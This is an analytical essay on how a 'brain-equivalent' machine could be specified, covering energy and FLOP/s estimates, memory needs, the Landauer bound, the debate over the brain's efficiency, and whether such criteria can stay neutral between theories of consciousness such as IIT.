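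Some people treat the brain's efficiency as a reason to doubt that human-level machines are possible. The physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed in 2015 that a computer with the brain's storage and processing power would need more than 10 TW, within a factor of two of humanity's power consumption. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligent machine is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply.

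In his reply to Krauss, Sandberg estimates that the world's computers use an average of 25 nanojoules per operation. At that rate, 10 TW supports 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is more than most estimates of what a brain does. Good hardware also uses much less energy than the average. A 2016 graphics chip used about 0.04 nanojoules per operation, which would reduce the total to 16 GW, and the trillion operations per joule that Sharma assumes for 2026 would reduce it to 0.4 GW. These operations differ in precision, so the comparison is rough, but an energy requirement that better hardware alone could reduce 25,000-fold isn't much of a barrier.

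He mainly argues that AI built from scratch need not do what the brain does. A person sorting a list uses billions of neurons to carry out steps that a computer performs directly. Even a model of neurons can be simplified. Simulating one millisecond of a neuron takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations with the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations and 13 with a simpler model that produces similar spikes. If intelligence depends only on the higher-level steps, the brain shows that it can run on 20 W, but other designs might need more or less power.

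In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) thinks such shortcuts will fail for anything truly brain-like. She imagines using a forearm to send signals. A digital code uses two positions, so each arm carries one bit. A code that uses the exact angle carries much more, but it would be hard to transfer to an object that doesn't bend the same way. She argues that brains evolved under pressure to use few resources, so they will rely on every useful property of living cells, including their chemistry. A digital machine would need enormous resources to simulate that chemistry. She concludes that human-like general intelligence isn't feasible on digital hardware and might require living cells.

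Her premise about evolution is plausible, but her conclusion also requires that the chemical details matter for the abilities in question. She acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and she cites one extremely simplified model of the cortex that performed surprisingly well. She leaves for later work the question of how much energy a simulation with the chemistry would use. By "human-like" she means having the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding. She allows that digital systems may already have an alien kind of intelligence, and a specification of human-level performance requires only that.

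The disagreement is therefore mostly about emulation. Chirimuuta's argument gives a good reason to expect very high energy use if a specification requires a machine to reproduce the brain's mechanisms down to its molecules. Sandberg's argument applies if the machine only has to do the same tasks, and the energy current language models use per word supports him, at least for language.

Whether to set an energy limit depends on what the specification is for. A limit makes sense for a robot that has to carry its own battery, or for a buyer who wants to know whether a machine is cheaper to run than an employee. But if a scientist wants to know whether a machine can reason as well as a person, a limit could make the same system fail on one chip and pass on a more efficient one, even though its answers were identical. In that case it is better to report energy use alongside the result than to make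 it a condition for passing.

Anyone who sets a power limit should first apply it to people, as with every other necessary criterion. Published figures for the brain differ. Jamadar and colleagues use about 17 W, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12 W. Both are below 20 W, but a strict 20 W limit could still disqualify someone with a large or unusually active brain. The limit would need a margin based on measurements of real people, taken at the same system boundary as the machine's.

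## Computation, memory and thermodynamic limits

People who compare computers with brains often measure computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. Researchers can estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's work, but they can't measure this figure directly from a brain. A person who takes two minutes to multiply two long numbers performs less than 0.01 FLOP/s at that task, while the brain's synapses handle trillions of signals a second.

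Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He considered only inputs and outputs. One of his example tasks is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. The machine may use any method, so his estimates concern human-level performance. He aimed to estimate how much computing power is enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by looking at one old bridge. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

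### Four ways to estimate FLOP/s

Carlsmith's mechanistic method asks how many operations a computer needs to reproduce the signals that brain cells send each other. The model can leave out anything inside a cell that doesn't affect those signals. He starts with the synapses, which number 10^14 to 10^15 and receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average:

(10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1 per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving per second.

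Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire around 100 times per second, which is too high. According to Lennie's energy budget, even 13 times per second would use more energy than the whole body does.

In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike for complications, such as a synapse's effect building up and fading over about 20 milliseconds. Simulating the synapses therefore takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

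The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The table shows how much the computation required depends on the neuron model, assuming the brain has 10^11 neurons.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 every 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 per ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
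| Seven-layer artificial network | About 10^7 per ms | 10^21 |

The last row comes from a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The networks needed seven layers, but one hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed the effects of a single type of receptor. Carlsmith considers this suggestive but weak evidence, because it was a single unpublished result and a smaller network might have worked. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer predicting its path can. He uses the Hodgkin–Huxley figure as his upper estimate and thinks it is probably more than enough.

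Learning seems to add little to the computation required. The standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them, and slower changes in the brain add less. In adult mice, only 3–5% of the small spines on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith also thinks other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, plausibly need comparatively few operations. This leaves the overall range at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

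The functional method estimates the computation needed for the whole brain by scaling up from a part whose job a computer can already do. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second could do the work of a retina, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, this gives 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

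The retina is a convenient example because researchers can control the light entering it and record the spikes leaving through about a million nerve fibres. However, Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 calculations per second per fibre, while some recent artificial networks that predict retinal spikes use at least ten million per cell. Scaling up from those networks would give at least 10^18 calculations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

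The limit method divides the brain's 20 W power consumption by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This gives an upper limit of about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second, as derived below in the section on the Landauer bound.

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* notes that besides calculating, a computer has to move data between its parts, which takes time, space and wiring. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the rate at which a machine follows the links in a network. AI Impacts estimates 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain. In a small sample of computers, it found about 1.7 × 10^9 TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, which is a big assumption, its TEPS would correspond to roughly 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith has not vetted these estimates.

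Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance if it had the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These are rough personal probabilities, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

The FLOP/s figure is useful for planning but would be a poor pass mark, because a computer with 10^17 FLOP/s may do nothing useful if its software is bad. A machine that did everything a person can with 10^12 FLOP/s should pass.

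### What emulation and current models need

Emulation can need far more computation, because the model has to reproduce mechanisms that may not matter for any task. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study gave figures from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to expect the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons, at 10^18, and the chemistry of metabolism, at 10^25. Carlsmith suspects that the choice of participants affected the result, and notes that the 10^18 figure seems inconsistent with the method used for the others, which would give 10^19.

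Current language models need much less. A standard model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. For LLaMa-3.1-405B, speaking at 200 words a minute with two tokens per word, this comes to

2 × 405 billion × 6.7 tokens per second ≈ 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

This is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range and nearly 200 times less than 10^15. Yet the same model, with its persona prompt, did about as well as the human witnesses in the San Diego Turing tests. A model that generates nine hidden tokens for every visible one would need ten times as much computation, still well under 10^15.

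This fits Carlsmith's estimate, at least for short conversations. But a person who is talking also sees, moves and remembers the conversation the next day, and the language model does none of this. Failures don't tell us much about the estimate either. An Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If a system running on that chip can't do a person's job, the estimate may be too low, or the developers may not have found the right software.

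Creating a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. If a specification limits computation, it has to state whether training counts.

### Memory and speed

Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can access it quickly enough, but real machines often don't meet these conditions. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a human-sized brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic strengths, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

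A common estimate of the brain's memory multiplies the number of synapses by the information in each one. A 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues put this at a minimum of 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. With 10^14 synapses, the total is

10^14 × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 59 TB,

and with 10^15 it is 590 TB. Other researchers think a synapse may store one bit or even a quarter of a bit. At a quarter of a bit, 10^14 synapses would hold only about 3 TB.

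An emulation also has to record which two neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so identifying both takes 74. With the 4.7 bits for each synapse's strength, storing all the synapses takes roughly 1,000 to 10,000 TB, unless the program can compress the wiring or regenerate it as Izhikevich did.

These figures may have little to do with how much a person knows. Sandberg mentions psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate that people may learn only about a gigabit over a lifetime. That is 125 megabytes, and 590 TB is nearly five million times as much. To assess human-level performance, it makes more sense to test what the system remembers after a day or a month than to require a particular amount of storage.

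Memory is the harder requirement for current hardware. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so storing 59 TB takes about 740 chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. At 3.3 TB per second, each chip needs 24 milliseconds to read its share once, so the whole machine could use every stored synaptic strength about 40 times a second. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need about 24 times as many chips, unless it read only the synapses receiving spikes.

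A specification also has to require responses in real time. If a task takes an hour at 10^15 FLOP/s, a computer running at 10^13 FLOP/s needs 100 hours to perform the same operations. It could pass an untimed exam but couldn't hold a conversation or catch a ball. Adding chips can increase the total speed but doesn't shorten every delay, because some steps depend on earlier ones and signals take time to travel between chips. The specification should set a maximum response time for each task, based on how long people take.

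### The Landauer bound

A bit of memory can hold 0 or 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one and the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least kT ln 2. This minimum is the Landauer bound, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At body temperature, 310 K, it is

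1.381 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 J.

A system that uses 20 W can therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21) ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at body temperature as 1.3 × 10^-21 J, which is too low by a factor of 2.3. The error affects several of his other figures, and Carlsmith's literature review repeats one of them.

| Quantity | Sandberg's figure | Corrected figure |
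|---|---|---|
| Least heat per erased bit | 1.3 × 10^-21 J | 2.97 × 10^-21 J |
| Most erasures per second at 20 W | 1.6 × 10^22 | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| Per neuron, with 100 billion neurons | 160 billion | 67 billion |
| Per synapse, with 8,000 synapses per neuron | 20 million | 8.4 million |
| Least power for erasing 10^11 bits per second | 1.3 × 10^-10 W | 3.0 × 10^-10 W |

The last row comes from Sandberg's estimate of how much information the brain actually loses. In a chaotic network, small differences between states grow while other differences disappear, so the network's exact earlier state cannot be recovered. A study of one simple neuron model found that each neuron loses about one bit per spike. At that rate, a brain with 10^11 neurons each firing once a second would lose 10^11 bits per second, which requires only 3 × 10^-10 W.

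The brain's 20 W is nearly eleven orders of magnitude more than that. If the estimate is even roughly right, the limit of 6.7 × 10^21 is a very poor guide to what the brain does. In Open Philanthropy's notes of an interview, the physicist Jared Kaplan compares such limits to taking the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in an American election.

Carlsmith's limit method converts a bound on the bits the brain erases into a bound on FLOP/s, which also requires assuming that a computer needs no more than about one operation per erased bit. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, but he thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more FLOP/s than this bound.

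Kaplan still finds the bound useful for answering people who say we don't know how much the brain computes, or who think that doing its work requires a very detailed biophysical simulation. The next table applies the bound to Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation figures, assuming that each operation erases only one bit.

| What the emulation models | FLOP/s | Least power at 310 K |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 | 3 microwatts |
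| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 3 milliwatts |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 30 kW |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 3 MW |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^22 W |

The last figure is about 170,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If these estimates are right, no conventional computer could meet a specification that required it to simulate the brain's metabolism on 20 W. The brain can run on 20 W because its molecules interact without erasing a bit for every step that a simulation would have to calculate.

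Cooling the computer doesn't avoid the limit if the refrigerator counts as part of the system. At 77 K, each erasure releases only about a quarter as much heat as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving when it pumps that heat into the warmer surroundings.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

Krauss claimed that a computer with the brain's capabilities would need 10 TW, but little of such a figure comes from physical limits. He put the brain's power at about 10 W, a trillion times less. Closing the gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at one doubling every three years. Sandberg replies that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would shorten the time to about 63 years.

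At Sandberg's average of 25 nanojoules per operation, Krauss's 10 TW supports 4 × 10^20 operations per second. The thermodynamic minimum for that rate is 1.2 W if each operation erases one bit, or 38 W if each erases 32 bits. Krauss's figure is more than a hundred billion times either minimum, so nearly all of it reflects the hardware of the time.

The bound matters more at the end of his forecast. After 40 doublings, an operation would use about 2.3 × 10^-20 J, enough to erase about eight bits. A conventional computer that erased 32 bits per operation could never reach that efficiency. So if the brain's work required 4 × 10^20 such operations per second, no conventional computer could do it on 10 W.

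But that number of operations is doubtful. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, Sandberg's average hardware would need 25 MW, and hardware with the trillion operations per joule that Sharma assumes for 2026 would need 1 kW. Anyone who uses an energy argument against human-level AI therefore has to defend their estimate of the number of operations first.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer bound applies only when a computer discards information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output. A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to recover the previous one, and in principle it can compute while releasing arbitrarily little heat.

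Takahashi and Hayashi use reversible steps to prove their result about blank memory. Suppose a robot has to learn an unknown string of n bits, and its own n-bit memory contains only zeros. For each unknown bit z and memory bit m, it performs the operation

(z, m) → (z, m ⊕ z),

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the string is 1011, the memory changes from 0000 to 1011. Repeating the operation would restore the zeros, so the robot has learned the whole string without erasing anything. For any amount of heat, however small, a slow enough version of this process releases less.

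To learn another string, the robot needs a blank memory again. It can reverse the operation, but then it forgets the first string. Or it can erase the memory, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. A system with limited memory that keeps learning will eventually have to release this heat. Even without erasure, the heat approaches zero only as the time needed grows without limit. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore want testers to report bits per second alongside bits per joule. A system that must answer in real time cannot slow down indefinitely to reach the zero-heat limit.

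Researchers disagree about whether a useful reversible computer can be built. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), physicists who study the thermodynamics of computation largely ignore the idea because they consider it unworkable. Their view is a reason not to expect such machines soon, but it doesn't show that they are physically impossible. An energy criterion that cites the Landauer bound should state that it assumes conventional, irreversible hardware.

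### How close the brain is to practical limits

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for a computer of its size. If so, engineers can't expect to build a conventional machine that does the brain's work on a tiny fraction of its power. Cannell was partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the brain used about a million times more energy than necessary.

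Cannell argues that the Landauer bound holds only for a bit so unreliable that it is useless, or for an infinitely slow process, and that reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt (eV), roughly 50 times the bound. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and counts this energy every time a bit moves from one tile to the next. This gives a total of 0.1 to 1 W for the brain's wiring. A synapse that multiplies signals with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charged particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 W for the whole brain.

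*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's analysis. It argues that a computer may need 1 eV to hold a bit reliably, but can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with analogue signals. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication below 0.32 eV, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000 eV.

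Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which dissipate that energy in their wires instead of recovering it. He accepted that he should have said so more consistently. He also objected that the figure for digital multiplication ignored the circuits and wires that a real multiplier needs.

That reply does not justify the tile model, because the model is supposed to describe ordinary wires. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest to check Cannell's claims and includes two strong objections to the model. Steven Byrnes pointed out that when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire at almost the same time. The wire never holds a row of separate bits, so it doesn't have to copy a bit from tile to tile.

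Another participant, spxtr, calculated what happens in 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. A 1 W signal loses 0.906 W as heat on the way, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits per second:

0.906 W ÷ (160 × 10^9 per second) ÷ 100,000 mm ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10 femtojoules, more than 150 times what the cable uses. The cable is far too thick for a chip, but a physical law about wires would still have to apply to it. According to spxtr, wires on chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of engineering constraints.

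The contest's organiser had found Cannell's case persuasive enough to give a talk on it, but became much more sceptical after the debate. The organiser calls this a layman's assessment. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel also thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit. He cites biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate roughly five bits.

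The critics have the better case on thermodynamics. Cannell's more practical point, that brains save energy by storing information where they use it, does not depend on the tile model. He estimates that moving 10^15 bits over 3 cm takes about 3,000 J with typical chip wiring, so a computer that fetched a brain's worth of connection strengths from separate memory 100 times a second would use 300 kW on this alone. The brain leaves the strengths in the synapses and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which he estimates is about 10,000 times more efficient. Neuromorphic chips rely on the same principle. The energy needed to move data makes 20 W a hard target for conventional engineering, but it doesn't show that physics forbids a machine from using less.

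### Using size to rule out a lookup table

Physical limits are more useful against Blockhead, Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table. McDermott's calculation was for 50 exchanges, but much shorter tests can rule out a table, because the table's size grows exponentially with conversation length.

If a judge sends R bits of information per second for t seconds, the lookup table has to cover about 2^(Rt) different inputs. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Markus Meister's estimate that various human movements carry 10 to 40 bits per second. Zheng and Meister later argued for about 10 bits per second across human behaviour generally, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). At that rate, a five-minute chat has 2^3000, or about 10^903, possible inputs. Even at 1 bit per second, which is roughly one letter of ordinary English, there are about 10^90 possible inputs,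 more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Conversely, the next table shows the longest conversation that a given amount of storage could cover, on the generous assumption that each entry takes only one bit or one atom.

| Storage | At 10 bits per second | At 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-405B at two bytes per parameter (810 GB) | 4 seconds | 43 seconds |
| High estimate of the brain's synaptic memory (590 TB) | 5 seconds | 52 seconds |
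| Every atom in the Earth (about 10^50) | 17 seconds | 2 minutes 46 seconds |
| Every atom in the observable universe | 27 seconds | 4 minutes 26 seconds |

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber defended behavioural tests by adding a limit on the machine's size. Conversation alone can't rule out a machine that looks up its replies in a big enough table. But if a machine within the size limit keeps answering sensibly for long enough, it can't have stored all the conversations in advance and must be working out at least some of its replies. The tester only needs to know how much the machine can store, and doesn't have to inspect how it works.

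The argument depends on how unpredictable the judges are. In the San Diego games, the median conversation had eight messages, of which the judge may have sent about four. If each was equally likely to be any of 1,000 common remarks, there were only 10^12 possible sequences. On the same generous assumption, a table the size of LLaMa could hold them all. Judges who use random words, make up new puzzles and refer to earlier answers would push the number far beyond that.

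A size limit does not exclude more compact tricks, such as ELIZA's simple rules, so the judges have to detect these from the program's poor answers.

A specification could apply Shieber's reply by setting a storage limit and a minimum conversation length. With a limit of 590 TB and judges who supply at least 1 bit per second, no complete table could cover a conversation longer than 52 seconds. The limit has to cover all storage inside the system boundary, including any database the machine can reach over the internet during the test.

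## Whether the criteria can do without a theory of consciousness

Testers can apply nearly all the criteria described so far without deciding which theory of consciousness is true. Whether a system that meets them is conscious is a separate question whose answer depends on the theory. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see red or have a headache. A criterion is theory-neutral if people who disagree about what produces experience can apply it and get the same result.

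### The case for neutral criteria

Each criterion uses a quantity that anyone with the right equipment can measure, such as the share of judges who pick the machine, an exam score or the joules used per task. A tester who thinks consciousness is a kind of computation will get the same measurements as one who thinks it requires an immaterial soul.

Turing likewise argued in 1950 that nobody had to solve the mystery of consciousness before running his imitation game, though he agreed that there was a mystery. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that nobody could agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, he wrote, people politely assume that everyone thinks.

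Nobody can apply Jefferson's requirement as a criterion for brain equivalence, because no instrument shows whether an emotion caused a poem. Turing suggested questioning the machine about its choice of words, as an examiner would. A tester can do that and compare the answers with a human poet's.

Even an experiment about consciousness can supply a criterion that is neutral between theories of consciousness. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) describe visual masking, in which a second image follows a briefly flashed one. If the gap is short enough, people report not seeing the first image. A tester could show the same images to a machine and a group of people and record how often each reports seeing the first image at each gap, without having to decide whether the machine sees anything. With an equivalence margin of five percentage points, the machine passes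 if its rate is demonstrably within five points of the human rate at every gap.

### Reports of experience that a machine has copied

People talk about their experiences, so a machine that passes for human has to do so too. A language model can learn this from human text whether or not it feels anything. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) call such systems "anthropomimetic" because developers train them to reproduce the observable products of human thought and conversation. A language model learned to describe pain by imitation, whereas nobody supposes that an injured animal learned to cry out by imitating other creatures in pain.

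This is a good reason to doubt that the machine's words are evidence of experience, but it doesn't affect the measurement. If judges correctly identify the machine in half of their games, the result is the same regardless of how the machine learned to talk.

A specification can stay neutral about consciousness by treating a machine's reports of experience as behaviour and comparing them with what people do. It would stop being neutral if it ignored the reports on the grounds that a machine can't mean them, or if it accepted "I am conscious" as proof. Chandaria and colleagues suggest checking whether a system's reports fit its later actions. For example, a system that says it is confused should then ask for clarification, slow down or make more mistakes. Suppose people's error rate rises from 10% to 25% after they say they are confused, while the machine's stays at 10%. The machine has failed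 to match people on this measure, regardless of what either feels.

### Choosing which internal features must match

Criteria about a system's internal workings are harder to keep neutral between theories of consciousness. A definition of emulation has to state which of the brain's mechanisms the model must reproduce. Any test that compares a model's internal activity with the brain's requires a similar choice. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, regard the right level of description for modelling conscious processing as a crucial open question. They also cite the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's point that functional similarity is a matter of degree, because it depends on how finely one describes the two systems.

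Three testers might compare the same model with the same brain by different standards. Anna requires matching average activity in each brain region, Ben requires matching spikes from every neuron, and Carla also requires matching chemistry inside each cell. The model could pass Anna's test and fail the other two. If Carla chose her standard because she thinks experience depends on cell chemistry, she has built an unstated theory of consciousness into the specification.

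Chandaria and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the Specificity Problem. Researchers developed theories of consciousness almost entirely by studying humans and other mammals, so they don't know which features of those brains are essential to consciousness.

One reply is that testers can choose the level of detail by removing a feature from the model and checking whether it predicts the brain's outputs less accurately. Suppose a model with cell chemistry predicts 90% of a brain's responses correctly, and a simpler model predicts 89%. If the specification allows a loss of two percentage points, testers can leave out the chemistry. But if the simpler model predicts only 60% when the brain is under anaesthetic, they have to keep the chemistry for any specification that covers anaesthesia. Farisco and colleagues accept that a model may not need every low-level detail to reproduce some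 higher-level properties, though they think any computational model would fall short of a comprehensive simulation of the whole brain.

This reply only partly succeeds, because someone still has to decide which outputs matter, and the procedure will discard any feature that doesn't affect those outputs, even if experience depends on it. The three testers can apply one another's criteria and get the same results, so they don't need to agree on a theory of consciousness to use them. But their reasons for choosing a criterion may depend on such a theory, so the specification should state those reasons.

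### What the name suggests

Human brains are conscious, but we can infer that a "brain-equivalent" system is also conscious only if consciousness depends solely on the features that the specification compared. The inference would hold under functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of, if the specification compared the right functions. It would fail under most other theories of consciousness.

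Medicine has a similar term, "bioequivalent", which regulators apply to a generic drug if its active ingredient reaches the bloodstream at about the same rate and in about the same amount as the original's. It doesn't mean that the two pills taste the same. Doctors understand this, so the term causes little trouble, but few people outside a laboratory would know what "brain-equivalent" covers.

A certificate can list the criteria and state that they do not test for consciousness. That is enough for a careful reader, but some people will remember only the label. Chandaria and colleagues warn that wrongly treating a machine as conscious could divert resources from people and animals and make the machine harder to monitor, while wrongly denying that it is conscious could allow suffering on a huge scale. A narrower label, such as "equivalent in conversation and memory", makes people less tempted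 to conclude that the machine is or is not conscious.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers defines a functional organisation by listing a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on the inputs. He argues that two systems with the same organisation at a fine enough grain, and in corresponding states, have the same kind of experience.

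Chalmers first supposes that he is wrong, and that a silicon robot could have exactly the same organisation as his brain but no experience. He then imagines replacing his neurons one by one with chips. Each chip responds to every incoming signal just as the neuron did, so his behaviour never changes. Before the first replacement, he is at a basketball game, enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms. After the last one, he is a copy of the robot and experiences nothing, so his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.

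If experience vanishes suddenly as chips replace neurons, replacing a single neuron could remove a whole field of experience, and a surgeon could turn that field on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. Chalmers considers this very unlikely because known fundamental laws don't contain such jumps.

If experience fades, then someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees only a tepid pink. Joe still says that the uniforms are bright red, and judges that they look bright red to him, because his organisation is unchanged. He is attentive and rational, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences and can never find out. Chalmers thinks this is implausible too, and concludes that the robot would have been conscious.

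Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument, not a proof. An opponent can accept that Joe is possible, or deny that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle is consistent with the laws of nature allowing only neurons, glia and similar cells to realise the organisation required for consciousness. In that case the principle would be true but would not apply to any silicon machine.

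The argument supports inferring consciousness from a sufficiently detailed brain emulation but not from humanlike conversation, because a language model can talk like a person without being organised anything like a brain.

### Two systems with the same behaviour

Integrated information theory (IIT), by contrast, holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of the system's influence on itself would be lost by cutting the system in two at its weakest point. A feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, has a Φ of zero, so IIT counts it as unconscious no matter how it behaves.

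*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates this with three small systems that count coins. They give the same outputs for the same inputs and have equivalent overall dynamics, but their parts affect one another differently, so according to the theory they differ in consciousness.

In an example from Chandaria and colleagues, a network of four units has a Φ of 391.25 ibits, the unit that IIT uses. A computer of 117 units that reproduces the network's output exactly has a Φ of less than 6 ibits. A tester who saw only the outputs could not tell the two apart.

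Farisco and colleagues explain that, according to integrated information theory (IIT), a digital simulation of the brain cannot be conscious, but a neuromorphic computer made of physical neuron-like parts could be. A digital and a neuromorphic whole-brain emulation might therefore predict the same brain equally well and pass the same specification, even though IIT implies that only the neuromorphic one could be conscious.

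### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could support a theory of this type. Two simple networks can illustrate their argument. Each takes input from a light at three moments and outputs whether the light flashed an odd or even number of times.

The looped network has two units, A and B. A switches on if either the light or B is on, but not both. B then copies A and sends the signal back to A in time for the next moment. The loop therefore stores whether the count so far is odd.

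The unfolded network has a separate unit for each moment, and signals only move forward. Unit 1 switches on if the light is on at the first moment. Unit 2 switches on if either unit 1 or the light at the second moment is on, but not both. Unit 3 does the same with unit 2 and the light at the third moment.

If the light is on, off and then on again, A's successive states are 1, 1 and 0, and so are the states of the three units in the unfolded network. Both networks output "even", and they match on all eight possible sequences. Yet according to IIT, the looped network has a Φ above zero, and so a trace of consciousness, while the unfolded network has none.

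The same trick works on a larger scale, because both looped and feedforward networks can approximate any input–output function as closely as anyone likes. The argument has four premises:

- Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements based on people's reports.
- For any network with loops, there are feedforward networks with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
- No experiment can distinguish two such networks without looking inside them.
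- Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

Supporters of IIT must then either accept that the unfolded network might be conscious, which makes their theory false, or insist that it isn't, with no reason except the theory itself. Doerig and colleagues say that the second choice puts the theory outside science.

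Doerig and colleagues apply the dilemma to a person. In their example, surgeons replace the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same spikes as the tissue it replaced, so the rest of the brain works as before. The person still says that the rain sounds like music. A supporter of IIT has to claim that the person's experience of sound has changed, although neither the person nor any experimenter could notice a difference in what the person says or does.

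An engineer can also do the reverse and raise a feedforward network's Φ as high as they like without changing its outputs. They insert a device with a very high Φ, then add a second network that cancels the device's effect. With the right device, according to Doerig and colleagues, IIT would imply that a system reporting a picture of a cat is really experiencing the smell of ham.

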